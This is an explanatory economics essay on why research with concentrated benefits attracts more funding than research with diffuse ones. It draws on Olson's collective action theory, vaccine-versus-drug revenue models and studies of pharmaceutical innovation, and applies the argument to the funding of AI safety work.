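# Concentrated and diffuse benefits and the funding of AI safety research

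## What makes the benefits of research concentrated or diffuse?

Research often benefits people who did not pay for it. A company that develops a drug earns money from the patients who take it, but a statistician who publishes a better way to run drug trials earns almost nothing from the far larger number of patients who eventually get safer drugs. Economists have argued since at least the 1960s that this difference affects which research people fund. The question is whether research with a few paying beneficiaries gets more money than its value to society justifies, while research that helps very many people a little is underfunded. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because drug sales, disease counts and research budgets are recorded. The same question applies to research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), some of which improves a company's own product and some of which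 lowers risks for people who will never buy anything from the company.

A benefit is concentrated when it goes to a few people or firms who each gain enough to pay for it or organise for it, and diffuse when it is spread over so many people that none of them has much reason to do either. A commenter on the post *a rocket interpretability analogy* (2024), on the online forum LessWrong, gave an everyday example of a diffuse benefit. He was confident that a well-liked linear algebra textbook had helped machine learning research, but found it hard to name anything concrete that it had improved. The textbook's author earns a royalty on each copy, regardless of how much that copy helps the field.

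### Three meanings of "concentrated"

Benefits may be called "concentrated" because each beneficiary gains a lot, because someone can charge for the gain, or because the beneficiaries are few enough to organise. One word seems to cover all three conditions because they often occur together, but they don't always.

A rare disease has few sufferers, and each may have decades of life at stake. Whether anyone can charge for helping them is a separate matter. If the best treatment turns out to be a change of diet, or an old drug that any manufacturer may copy, the company that ran the trial has nothing exclusive to sell. (The US Orphan Drug Act exists partly to give companies something exclusive to sell for rare diseases.)

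A popular app may have millions of users who each get a few dollars' worth of convenience from it and who would never form an association to pay for its development. The seller doesn't need such an association, because billing software collects from each user at trivial cost and locks out anyone who stops paying.

Some groups can organise even though nobody can sell them what they want. If ten manufacturers all want a tariff on imports, no seller can supply it to one of them and withhold it from the other nine, but ten firms are few enough to meet and split the cost of a lobbyist.

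When the funder is a company, the power to charge probably matters most. The power to organise matters more when the money comes from a government that listens to lobbies or from a charity that the beneficiaries set up.

### A worked example

Suppose that two research projects each cost $30 million and are each worth $100 million to the people who benefit. The first is worth $10 million to each of ten firms. The researchers can license the result to all ten for $6 million apiece, which leaves each firm $4 million better off and brings in $60 million, twice the project's cost.

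The second project gives each of 100 million people a benefit worth $1. Nobody will pay more than that, and collecting a payment costs $2 per person, so the researchers would lose at least $1 on everyone they billed. If they billed everybody, they would lose at least $100 million on top of the $30 million that the research cost. Either project would leave society $70 million better off, but only the first can attract an investor who wants the money back.

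The captured share is the part of the benefit that the funder can collect, which economists call "appropriability". It includes savings as well as revenue, since a firm may fund research just to cut its own costs. The captured share is 60 percent in the first project and zero in the second.

The result depends on the $2 cost of collecting each payment. If collection cost five cents a person, the researchers could charge everyone 50 cents, keep 45, and take in $45 million. The same research, with the same beneficiaries, would then be a decent investment. Whether a benefit can be sold therefore depends partly on the technology of charging and on the law, both of which change. In the standard example, radio broadcasters once had no easy way to stop anyone from tuning in, but digital broadcasters do.

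### Public goods, spillovers and free riding

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable (*Public Goods*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. A grain of rice is rival, but a symphony is not, because any number of people can enjoy it. A good is excludable if its owner can keep non-payers from using it. A streetlight is not excludable, because whoever pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from walking home by its light. Food and clothes are both rival and excludable. A film in a cinema is excludable but non-rival until the seats fill up. Fish in the open sea are rival, but it is hard to keep anyone from catching them.

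A public good is neither rival nor excludable, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can shut out those who do not pay. National defence is the usual example, but scientific ideas fit too. The idea of the steam engine is a public good even though every actual steam engine is somebody's property. A patent makes an idea excludable for a time but does not make it rival, so a patent holder who charges a high price turns away people who could have used the idea without leaving less for anyone else.

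A spillover is a benefit of research that reaches people who did not pay for it. Most research has some, and a public good is the extreme case, where so much spills over that a private firm can expect to keep nothing. Estimates of the usual size differ widely. An introductory economics textbook, in a section also called *Public Goods*, suggests that perhaps a third or a half of the social benefit of a new invention goes to others. The economist William Nordhaus, whose work is summarised in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, estimated that innovators in the American economy outside farming captured about 2.2 percent of the total gain from innovation after the Second World War, leaving nearly 98 percent to others. The textbook's fraction seems to be a round number for teaching, and Nordhaus's is an average over nearly all of American business, so neither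 shows how much of the benefit an innovator would capture from a particular project.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, drew the standard conclusion that a free-enterprise economy will spend less on research than is ideal, partly because research is risky and partly because whoever pays for it can capture only some of the benefits. He expected the shortfall to be greater for more basic research.

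Spillovers give each beneficiary a reason to let somebody else pay, which is called free riding. The encyclopedia's entry on public goods gives the example of Bob and Sally, who would each gain $100 from a radio station that costs $150. If they split the cost, each ends up $25 ahead. But Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays for the station alone, he gains $100 instead of $25. If she doesn't pay, he gains nothing, but he would lose $50 by paying for it alone. Sally faces the same choice, so if both reason this way, there is no station, even though both would have preferred to split the cost.

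The incentive to free ride can cause harm even when no one free rides, as in Bob and Sally's case, where nothing is produced for either of them to free ride on. A companion entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, lists the conditions that create this incentive: what each member gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member probably gives up more by contributing than they get back from it, and one member's choice has little effect on anyone else's. Real people are less calculating than Bob and Sally. They care what others think of them, which encourages them to contribute, but they also dislike being the sucker who contributes for everyone, which discourages them. In experiments, people tend to become less willing to contribute out of regard for others as the group grows.

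### Why small groups organise more easily

The philosopher David Hume had noticed by 1740 that large groups find it harder to cooperate than small ones. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, he wrote, because each sees that the project will fail if he drops out, but a thousand neighbours will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The American economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on the same observation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He was arguing against a view then common in political science, that people with a shared interest will naturally act together to advance it. In his account, a large group of rational, self-interested people won't act together, even if they all agree about the goal, unless somebody compels them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part.

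He gave three reasons why larger groups find it harder to act in their common interest. Each member receives a smaller fraction of whatever the group achieves. One member, or a handful, is less likely to gain enough to pay for everyone. Finding the members, bargaining with them and running an organisation also cost more.

Olson gave the exact condition for an exception. Suppose a good is worth V to the whole group and costs C in total, and one member receives a fraction F of its value. That member gains F × V, and will pay for the entire good alone if F × V is greater than C. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

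Suppose the research result in the worked example is now open to all ten firms, whether or not they pay. Each firm receives a tenth of $100 million, so any one of them would fund a project that cost less than $10 million, but none would fund the $30 million project alone. They would have to strike a deal, which they might or might not manage. Olson called such a group "intermediate". If the gains are unequal and one large firm stands to receive $40 million, it will pay the whole $30 million, and the other nine will get their share for nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The 100 million people with a dollar each at stake are a "latent" group, and none of them would rationally spend more than a dollar on the project.

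Even a privileged group usually gets too little research, because the large firm counts only its own 40 percent of any further gain. If another $1 million of research would bring the group $2 million, the firm would receive only $800,000, so it would not fund the research.

Olson ended his book with the latent groups that had no lobby: taxpayers, consumers, migrant farm labourers, and the "multitudes with an interest in peace". The farm labourers each had a large and urgent interest, but they lacked a way to organise. In a 1971 appendix, he added pure research whose results nobody can patent and whose benefits can cover virtually the whole earth. A national government also has its own reason to underfund such research, since much of the benefit falls outside its borders.

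Writers often associate the slogan "concentrated benefits and dispersed costs" with Olson. *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs*, on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, points out that the fit is loose, because his main concern was how a group gets its own members to pay their dues. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, shows that politics, technology and culture, as well as group size, affect which groups in a society manage to act. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that, under certain conditions, looked after shared natural resources without state regulation or private ownership. Olson's theory is best read as describing a strong tendency, which is still reason to expect that research for latent groups will struggle to find private money.

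### Four kinds of AI safety work

Customers will pay for some kinds of AI safety and not for others, so dividing AI safety by who gains from it is more useful than treating it all as a public good. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) does treat it all as a public good, but adds that developers' temptation to free ride depends on how the safety of AI products affects what consumers do. Below, a developer is a company that trains a general-purpose AI model, and a deployer is a company that builds a product or service on it.

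Product safety work makes an AI product more reliable or acceptable to the customers who pay for it, so the gains go to those customers and to the companies that sell to them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. But a developer can capture much less than the full benefit of such work. In the game-theoretic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), the developer may invest too little because deployers and their customers keep part of the value of its safety spending.

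Shared safety research consists of methods and findings that lower the risk from AI systems regardless of who builds them. Everyone exposed to those systems benefits, and so do rival developers, who can use published methods for free. The legal analysis *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that exploratory work of this kind may be undersupplied because of its spillovers and large upfront costs. Coalitions can usually address AI risks better than single companies or countries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), but someone has to organize them. Olson argued that small groups organize more easily than large ones. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes making developers bear the cost of the risks they create, so that safety research would require coordination among a few developers rather than "countless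 potential victims".

In independent evaluation, a body other than the developer tests a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. This benefits regulators, businesses choosing a model, other researchers and the public, all of whom can read a published result without paying for it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the textbook definition of a public good to benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, because one group's use of a public benchmark does not reduce what is available to another.

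Public-interest work addresses harms to people who are not the company's customers, so the benefits go to those people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that does not appear in the companies' accounts. Prevention may benefit each victim enormously, but future victims do not know who they are, so it is hard for them to organise and impossible for anyone to charge them for the research. Companies may also have a reason to avoid such research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that the findings could hurt sales or invite regulation.

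A project can belong to more than one of these kinds. For example, a test that a developer builds for its own product becomes partly shared research when the developer publishes it.

### Out of proportion to what?

An industry may spend the wrong amount on research, or it may divide its spending badly among the possible uses. *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies* (Tassey, 2005) separates these two problems, which people often confuse when they complain about research funding. The second problem concerns the direction of research, and it is the one at issue here.

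"Out of proportion" means out of proportion to social value, which is the total gain to everybody, including people who pay nothing. Market size is a different measure. Suppose treatments for two diseases are equally hard to find and would each be worth $1 billion to society, but the first would bring in $500 million in sales and the second $100 million. If companies put five times as much research money into the first disease, a study that tested only whether research money follows market size would find a perfect fit. The money is still misdirected, because society gains as much from one treatment as from the other.

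In this example, the difference between a captured share of 50 percent and one of 10 percent distorts the direction of research. If both shares had been 10 percent, companies would have had no reason to favour either disease, and the only problem would have been too little research on both. Nordhaus's average of 2.2 percent is therefore relevant to the amount of research, but it cannot show by itself that the direction is wrong. Showing that requires knowing how the captured share varies between kinds of research.

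A proportionate division allocates money according to what the next dollar would achieve on each problem, not how much harm each problem does. A disease that kills a million people a year may deserve less new money than one that kills ten thousand, if nobody has a promising idea about the first and a good trial for the second is waiting for funds.

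## How does a company decide which research to fund?

A company that answers to investors funds a research project when it expects to collect more than the project costs. If B is the total benefit to everyone, s is the share of B that the company collects, and C is the cost, the company funds the project when s × B is greater than C. Economists compare the company with a social planner, an imaginary official who counts every benefit regardless of who receives it and so funds the project when B is greater than C.

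Suppose a firm is considering two projects that would each cost $40 million. A new coating for jet engine blades would be worth $100 million in total, and the firm could collect 60 percent of that from airlines. A quick test for contaminated food would be worth $1,000 million, but any laboratory could copy it, so the firm would collect only 3 percent. The firm would make a profit of $20 million on the coating, from revenue of $60 million, and a loss of $10 million on the test, from revenue of $30 million. It therefore funds the coating, which leaves society $60 million better off, and turns down the test, which would have left society $960 million better off.

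A project breaks even when the firm's captured share equals C divided by B. That is 40 percent for the coating but 4 percent for the test, so a low captured share doesn't always rule out a very valuable project. If the firm could collect 5 percent of the test's benefit, it would make $10 million. But if it had enough scientists for only one project, it would still choose the coating, which earns twice as much.

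Uncertainty widens the gap between the firm and the planner. If the coating had an even chance of working, its expected benefit would be $50 million, still more than its cost. The firm's expected revenue would be $30 million, less than the cost, so the firm would turn the project down. Tsoy's model of AI safety spending is based on the same comparison.

So far, the firm's only mistake is to turn down research that society needs. It never funds research that society would be better off without, because it can't collect more than the total benefit. That changes if the product harms outsiders. Suppose the coating gave off fumes that did $80 million of damage to people living near airports, and the firm didn't have to pay for it. The firm would still earn its $20 million, but society would end up $20 million worse off.

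### Why a treatment can earn more than a vaccine

Even a firm with complete control over its product may capture very different shares of the same benefit depending on when it sells. *Preventives Versus Treatments* (Kremer and Snyder, 2015) compares vaccines and other preventives, which people buy before they know whether they will fall ill, with treatments, which they buy afterwards.

In their example, a disease does $100 of harm to anyone who catches it, and one company can develop either a vaccine to prevent it or a drug to treat it. Both work perfectly and cost nothing to manufacture, and people will pay up to the value of the harm they expect to avoid. The company knows how risk varies across the population but not which people are at high risk, so it has to charge everyone the same price.

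If 100 people each have a 19 percent chance of catching the disease, the vaccine is worth $19 to each of them, and the company earns $1,900 by selling it to all 100. If it develops the drug instead, it can expect 19 people to fall ill and pay $100 each, which also comes to $1,900. It captures the whole benefit either way, so it develops whichever product is cheaper to research, as a planner would.

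Now suppose that 90 of the people have a 10 percent risk and the other ten are certain to fall ill. The expected number of cases is still 19, so the drug still earns $1,900. But the vaccine is worth $10 to 90 people and $100 to the other ten. The company earns $1,000 whether it charges $10 and sells to all 100 people or charges $100 and sells only to the ten at high risk.

Either price leaves $900 of the vaccine's value uncollected. At $10, the high-risk people each pay $90 less than the vaccine is worth to them. At $100, the other 90 people don't buy it, and about nine of them fall ill. The drug company avoids this problem because it sells to people who are already sick. Once sick, someone who had a 10 percent risk will pay the same $100 as someone who was certain to fall ill.

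The difference can lead the company to choose the wrong product. If research on the drug costs slightly less than $1,900 and research on the vaccine slightly more than $1,000, the company develops the drug, and society spends nearly $900 more than it needed to. If the drug costs slightly more than $1,900, the company develops neither, although the vaccine would prevent $1,900 of harm for little more than $1,000.

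Kremer and Snyder then added larger groups at lower risk. Each new group adds nine expected cases, and therefore $900 of drug revenue. It adds no vaccine revenue, because the company has to cut its price to a tenth to reach ten times as many buyers.

| People at risk | Expected cases | Drug revenue | Vaccine revenue | Vaccine as share of drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 19% | 19 | $1,900 | $1,900 | 100% |
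| 10 at 100%, 90 at 10% | 19 | $1,900 | $1,000 | 53% |
| The same, plus 900 at 1% | 28 | $2,800 | $1,000 | 36% |
| The same, plus 9,000 at 0.1% | 37 | $3,700 | $1,000 | 27% |

With enough groups, the ratio of vaccine revenue to drug revenue approaches zero. This is the worst possible pattern for a vaccine company, because no price earns more than any other. Statisticians call it a Zipf distribution. Kremer and Snyder derived a formula for the ratio:

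ratio = 1 − Z × (1 − m)

Here m is the lowest ratio possible for a disease this common, and Z measures how closely the spread of risk resembles the worst case, from zero (everyone at risk is equally likely to catch the disease) to one (the worst case). Rare diseases have a low m, so the vaccine can earn much less than the drug. If more than 74 percent of people would catch the disease, most people must be at high risk, and the vaccine will always earn at least half as much as the drug.

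### When the vaccine earns more

The bias reverses when people face similar risks beforehand but suffer very different amounts of harm. Suppose that all 100 people will catch a disease that does $10 of harm to 90 of them and $100 of harm to the other ten, and nobody can tell in advance who will suffer more. A vaccine is therefore worth $19, the average harm, to each person, so a company can earn $1,900 by selling it. Once people know how ill they are, a company selling a drug at a single price can earn only $1,000.

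Polio may be a real example. Only about 5 percent of infections cause any symptoms, and about 0.5 percent cause severe nerve damage. Companies developed vaccines against polio but no good drug for it, as the model would predict, though Kremer and Snyder note that a vaccine may have been scientifically easier to develop. A drug company can also avoid this problem if it can charge badly affected patients more, for example by selling hospitals an expensive intravenous version. If people differ only in income, neither product has an advantage, because the company faces the same income differences before and after people fall ill.

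An insurer or government that buys for everyone reduces the bias against vaccines. Suppose the company in the original example would otherwise sell its vaccine to the ten high-risk people for $100 each. An insurer that also covers the other 90 people creates another $900 of benefit, and if the insurer and the company split this equally, the company earns $1,450. That is more than $1,000 but less than the $1,900 it would earn from the drug. If the company would otherwise have sold the vaccine to everyone for $10, the insurer creates no extra benefit to split, and the company still earns $1,000.

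The bias persists because the two sides negotiate after the company has paid for the research. By then the buyer has no reason to pay the vaccine's full value, and the company knows this when it chooses what to develop. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A buyer could avoid it by committing to a high enough price before the research began.

### Testing the theory on real diseases

Kremer and Snyder estimated the size of the gap for HIV from a 2010 American health survey that asked people how many sexual partners they had had. If risk rises in proportion to that number, a company selling directly to consumers would earn 26 percent as much from a perfect vaccine as from a perfect drug. The figure rises to 38 percent in their most detailed version that allows for income. People at higher risk had slightly lower incomes, which narrowed the differences in what people would pay for a vaccine,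 and differences in income also reduced revenue from the drug.

The same method, without the adjustment for income, gave 55 percent for human papillomavirus (HPV), a much more common sexually transmitted infection, and 43 percent for heart attacks. The history of HIV and HPV prevention fits these figures. The drug company Gilead got approval to sell Truvada as an HIV treatment eight years before it got approval to sell it as a preventive, whereas Merck developed its HPV vaccine as a new product.

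These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. In an earlier version of the work, *Why Are Drugs More Profitable Than Vaccines?*, Kremer and Snyder (2003) estimated that HIV drugs would earn about twice as much revenue as a vaccine, a smaller gap than in either later estimate. They also gave a second reason for companies to prefer drugs: a vaccine slows the spread of a disease and so reduces its own future sales. All of these figures are calculations of what a company could earn, so they can't show what companies chose to research.

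For evidence of that, Kremer and Snyder examined 58 infectious diseases that American doctors must report to the health authorities. They classified a disease as having a distinct high-risk group if, for instance, it spread through sex or contact with animals, or mainly affected hospital patients or soldiers. Companies and other developers had produced a vaccine for about 56 percent of the diseases without such a group but only about 15 percent of those with one, a difference of 40.8 percentage points. For drugs the difference was 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

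The comparison with drugs matters because a disease that affects only a small group might be a poor market for any product. If that were the whole explanation, drugs for such diseases should have been scarcer too. However, 58 diseases is a small sample, and the contrast between vaccines and drugs was no longer statistically significant when Kremer and Snyder left out sexually transmitted infections. The study also counts finished products, not research spending, so many companies may have tried and failed to make a vaccine for a disease that has none. The study is decent evidence that the pattern of risk affects which products exist, but weaker evidence about how much money the bias diverts.

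### When companies chase the same reward

A company can also profit by taking a reward that a rival would otherwise have won. Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million and whoever makes it first collects it all. One company can spend $40 million for a 90 percent chance of success. If a second company spends another $40 million on much the same ideas, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 96 percent.

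Each company can then expect to earn $48 million in revenue at a cost of $40 million, so both enter the race. But the second company adds only $6 million of expected benefit. The other $42 million it expects to earn comes from the first company, whose expected revenue falls from $90 million to $48 million. The second company's entry therefore reduces society's expected net gain from the research from $50 million to $16 million. If the second company had spent its $40 million on the food test instead, it would have lost money, but society would have gained $960 million.

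A high captured share encourages this kind of race. If the winner could collect only 60 percent of the benefit, a company working alone would still expect to earn $54 million, but two competitors would expect less than $29 million each, so the second would stay out. A second team is not always wasteful. If two teams tried unrelated approaches to a discovery worth $200 million, and each had an even chance of success, the second team would add $50 million of expected benefit at a cost of $40 million.

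Across the economy, companies' innovations seem to benefit others more than they harm competitors. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites an estimate by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen that the social return on innovation is about twice the private return. That suggests companies do too little research on average, but particular fields can still attract too much.

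### Would capturing the full benefit solve the problem?

Economists who study the direction of research disagree about how much of its misdirection comes from differences in captured share. Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, attributes most of it to such differences and to harm to outsiders. In his model, scientists choose between two kinds of technology, and too many choose the one with the higher markup (the amount by which price exceeds production cost). Too many also choose a technology that does more harm to outsiders, such as one that burns fossil fuels. Because the number of scientists is fixed, too many in one field means too few in the other.

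He applied the model to health care, where he estimated average markups of 170 percent for companies that sell cures and 46 percent for companies in prevention. At those markups, companies keep about 63 cents above production cost from each dollar of sales for cures and 32 cents for prevention, or about twice as much for cures. He calculated that the best ratio of curative to preventive technology for society would be 43 to 45 percent of the ratio the market produces, and that the imbalance costs the equivalent of 5 or 6 percent of health care consumption.

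Acemoglu asks readers to treat these estimates with "ample caution". The direction of the bias is easier to believe than its size. Company accounts don't separate one product line from another, and he counts the major pharmaceutical companies as curative even though some of them also sell vaccines. His preventive group includes basic health providers and diagnostics firms as well as vaccine makers. He also found many studies of how research responds to the size of a market, but only one relevant to markups.

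Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that the market would misdirect research even if every innovator captured the full social value of their work. Too many researchers would go into "hot" fields, those with the highest expected return on a researcher's time. A field can be hot because its problems are very valuable, or because they are of modest value but easy to solve.

In their simplest example, two researchers can each work on a problem worth 3 or a problem worth 1. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, and two researchers on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. If both choose the valuable problem, the expected benefit is 1/2 × 3, or 1.5. If they split up, it is 3/8 × 3 plus 3/8 × 1, which is also 1.5, so a planner would be indifferent. But each researcher would rather share the valuable problem, for an expected reward of 0.75, than switch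 to the lesser one, for 0.375.

If the researchers have a second period to work on whatever remains unsolved, splitting up becomes better for society, with a total expected benefit of about 2.55, compared with 2.50 if both work on the same problem. A planner is in less of a hurry because a valuable problem left unsolved in the first period can still be solved in the second. But each researcher knows that the other may solve it first, so both still work on it.

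The difference in this example is small. In a version with many research fields, where researchers can't move to a new problem after solving one, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculated that the best allocation would be worth up to about 20 percent more than the market's. They think the losses could be much larger when researchers can move, but they based these rough calculations on a model and did not measure the loss in any real industry. They argue that the loss occurs because nobody owns an unsolved problem. A patent rewards whoever solves it but doesn't stop too many people from trying.

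*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) combines both kinds of distortion. In its model, firms race toward easy projects that are worth less, but they also take on difficult projects when they can capture more of the value. These incentives can have opposite effects, so the market may produce research that is too cautious or too ambitious. An earlier summary of the paper, reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), adds that patents and prizes may leave society worse off than no innovation policy. To correct the direction of research, a government would have to consider the inventions that firms could have made but didn't, which it can't see by looking at successful products.

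The two models make different assumptions about researchers. As Hopenhayn and Squintani point out, Bryan and Lemus assume that researchers can switch projects without losing anything and never duplicate one another's work. It is then best to put everyone on the most valuable project until it is finished and then move them all to the next, so the crowding that worries Hopenhayn and Squintani may not be a mistake. Which model fits better probably depends on the field. Switching is easy for a programmer who can start on a new problem the next morning, but expensive for a company that has built a specialised laboratory.

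In *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, a study of the Covid-19 pandemic, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) tried to measure the two distortions separately. They illustrate their argument with a vaccine worth 10 and an easier drug worth 6, where inventing either one halves the value of the other. Inventing the vaccine first is worth 13 to society (10 + 3), while inventing the drug first is worth 11 (6 + 5). But a firm with many competitors has little chance of winning the race for the second product, so it cares mostly about being first to invent something. If firms can invent the drug twice as fast, working on it offers the better immediate return, and they may all choose it.

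The researchers then used data on the firms that began Covid-19 projects between January and June 2020, mostly before large government subsidies arrived. They estimated that a planner would have had 74 percent more firms working on vaccines. Of that gap, 10.2 percent would have remained even if firms had captured the full benefit of their inventions. Most of the shortfall therefore came from firms capturing too little of the benefit, and the rest came from racing, which better rewards alone would not have fixed. The estimate depends on the researchers' model of how firms choose projects, and a pandemic is an unusual time to observe those choices.

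Their model also implies that making a whole field more profitable can worsen its direction. Higher rewards attract more firms, and having more rivals gives each firm more reason to choose a quick project over a valuable one. The total amount of research may also exceed the best level, which can't happen in the models of Acemoglu or Hopenhayn and Squintani, where the number of researchers is fixed.

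### Diffuse benefits that companies can sell

Companies can still have reason to fund research whose benefits are spread over many people. In Kremer and Snyder's example, when all 100 people had the same risk, the company collected $19 from each of them and captured the whole benefit. It lost revenue only when the benefit was more concentrated, with a larger share going to ten high-risk people whom it could not identify.

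Many small payments can support a large industry, even one whose products may do little good. Acemoglu notes that Americans spent more than $30 billion a year on dietary supplements in the 2010s, compared with about $10 billion on antibiotics, although no well-established studies had shown that the supplements worked.

Cheap delivery also seems to help more useful products get developed. Among the 58 diseases that Kremer and Snyder examined, those that mainly affect children were about 42 percentage points more likely to have a vaccine, after allowing for the type of organism that causes the disease, how common it is and whether it has a distinct high-risk group. They suggest this is because existing childhood immunisation programmes can deliver a new vaccine at low cost. However, only about eight of the diseases were in this category, and governments often subsidise childhood vaccines, which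 may also explain part of the difference.

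## Does research money in medicine follow concentrated payoffs?

The diseases that bring in the most money broadly do get the most new drugs, as expected if companies fund whatever they can charge for. But this is weak evidence that sales drive research, because patients and insurers start spending money on a condition once doctors have a good drug for it. Sales and research would therefore go together even if no company had looked at sales before choosing its projects.

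Acemoglu and Linn (2003), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the ages of the American population. They worked out how much people of each age spend on each type of drug, held that pattern fixed, and let only the number of people of each age change. If people in their sixties buy a lot of heart drugs, a rise in the number of sixty-year-olds enlarges the market for heart drugs. Recent inventions could not have affected how many people were born sixty years earlier.

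They then counted the drugs in each category that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. When demographic change made a market 1 percent larger, the number of new drugs rose by 4 to 6 percent. Approvals responded most to market size at the time and five to ten years later, which suggests that companies plan for the patients they expect to have.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response. A 1 percent larger market brought 0.23 percent more new drugs, an elasticity of 0.23. They studied drug sales in 14 countries between 1997 and 2007, and counted only new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient). They used population, national income and deaths from each group of diseases to isolate the part of market size that new drugs could not have caused.

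### Why the two estimates differ so much

Part of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted. Acemoglu and Linn's main figure includes generics, which are copies of existing drugs and much cheaper to bring to market. Generics responded more strongly than original drugs, but they can't account for the whole difference, because original drugs responded too and the published version of the study reports a large effect on drugs with new active ingredients.

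The two teams also measured markets differently. Acemoglu and Linn used the potential American market, as predicted by people's ages. Dubois and colleagues used the revenue that drugs would earn across all 14 countries over their lifetimes. They had only 11 years of sales data, so they filled in the missing years from the average sales history of similar drugs. Their elasticity of 0.23 is an average of separate estimates for each broad class of drug. Other statistical methods gave elasticities between 0.03 and 0.32.

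Dubois and colleagues can't say how much each difference in method matters, but they doubt the higher figure. An elasticity of 4 seems to imply that each additional drug gets cheaper to invent as companies invent more, but drug development has been getting more expensive. Most of the earlier estimates they review are around 0.5. Two of the exceptions are 2.75, from a study of vaccines, and 2.8, from a study of early clinical trials after the US government began subsidising prescription drugs for the elderly. Trials may respond more than finished drugs do, because a larger market may lead companies to test weaker candidates.

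### What an elasticity below one means

When the elasticity is below one, the number of new drugs rises by a smaller percentage than the size of the market. Taken literally, an elasticity of 0.23 means that a market ten times as large would get only about 1.7 times as many new drugs. Dubois and colleagues calculate that bringing one more drug to market takes about $2.5 billion of extra revenue over a drug's lifetime, or $203 million a year for 20 years. This figure is believable, since they cite estimates of $800 million to $1 billion for developing a new drug, and manufacturing, distribution and marketing take perhaps half of its revenue.

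They suggest several reasons for the weak response. More drugs in a market mean more competition and lower prices. Rival teams may duplicate each other's work, and the easy discoveries run out. A company may also need a bigger and more expensive trial to prove that its drug is better than existing ones.

But research spending may follow market size much more closely than the number of new drugs does. In the model that Dubois and colleagues use to interpret their results, companies keep entering a market until none of them makes a profit. Drugs cost nothing to manufacture in the model, so total spending on development equals total revenue. If revenue doubles, so does spending, and the number of new drugs grows by less only because each one costs more to develop. A low elasticity of new drugs therefore doesn't show that companies neglect large markets.

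### How long trials use up a patent

How much a company can earn from a drug also depends on how long it must wait to start selling it. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this in cancer research in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2013). Over about five years, the FDA had approved eight new lung cancer drugs, all for patients with the most advanced form of the disease. One of them, Avastin, extended survival from an estimated 10.3 months to 12.3. The FDA had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer, and had approved only six to prevent cancer of any kind.

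An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before testing a drug on patients. If they waited, a competitor might patent the drug first, or information from the trials might make it unpatentable. Each year of testing therefore uses up a year of the patent.

Cancer trials usually have to show that a drug helps patients live longer, which takes much less time when the patients are close to death. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A biotechnology company paid for one, which tested a drug on men whose cancer had spread through the body. It followed them for about 13 months and took three years in all. The National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the other, which tested a treatment on men whose cancer was still confined to the prostate. It followed them for about nine years and took 18 years in all.

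Suppose that L is the number of years between filing the patent and selling the drug, and that society values each year of a drug's use at a fraction *d* of the year before, to allow for interest and for the chance that a better drug replaces it. If the patent is the only thing keeping copies off the market, the share of the drug's useful life that falls under the patent is:

share = 1 − *d*^(20 − L)

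If *d* is 0.95, the company has the market to itself for 58 percent of the drug's useful life after a three-year trial, but only 10 percent after an 18-year trial. Patients also lose from the longer wait, but the formula accounts for that by discounting the patented years and the total useful life in the same way.

Impatient investors make the difference larger. If the company values each year at 0.90 of the one before, while society still uses 0.95, the shares fall to 35 percent and 4 percent, and the short trial's advantage grows from about sixfold to about tenfold. American law restores half a year of patent to some companies for each year of trials, up to five years, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

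To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues collected data on cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 and matched the trials to the survival rates of eligible patients.

| Aim of trial | Patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Treat cancer that has returned | Very few | Over 17,000 |
| Treat cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
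| Treat cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | About 10,000 |
| Treat cancer that has not spread | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
| Prevent cancer | Not applicable | Fewer than 500 |

Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, each ten-percentage-point increase in five-year survival was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. Market size didn't explain this pattern, which was much the same after the researchers allowed for the number of patients or the years of life lost, and when they compared different stages of the same cancer.

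### Is early-stage cancer just harder to research?

Scientists might have fewer good ideas for treating early cancers. Budish and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at leukaemias and lymphomas, where companies can often use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival. In a leukaemia trial, researchers can count blood cells and examine bone marrow instead of waiting for survival data. In their sample of approved drugs, 92 percent of those for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53 percent for other cancers.

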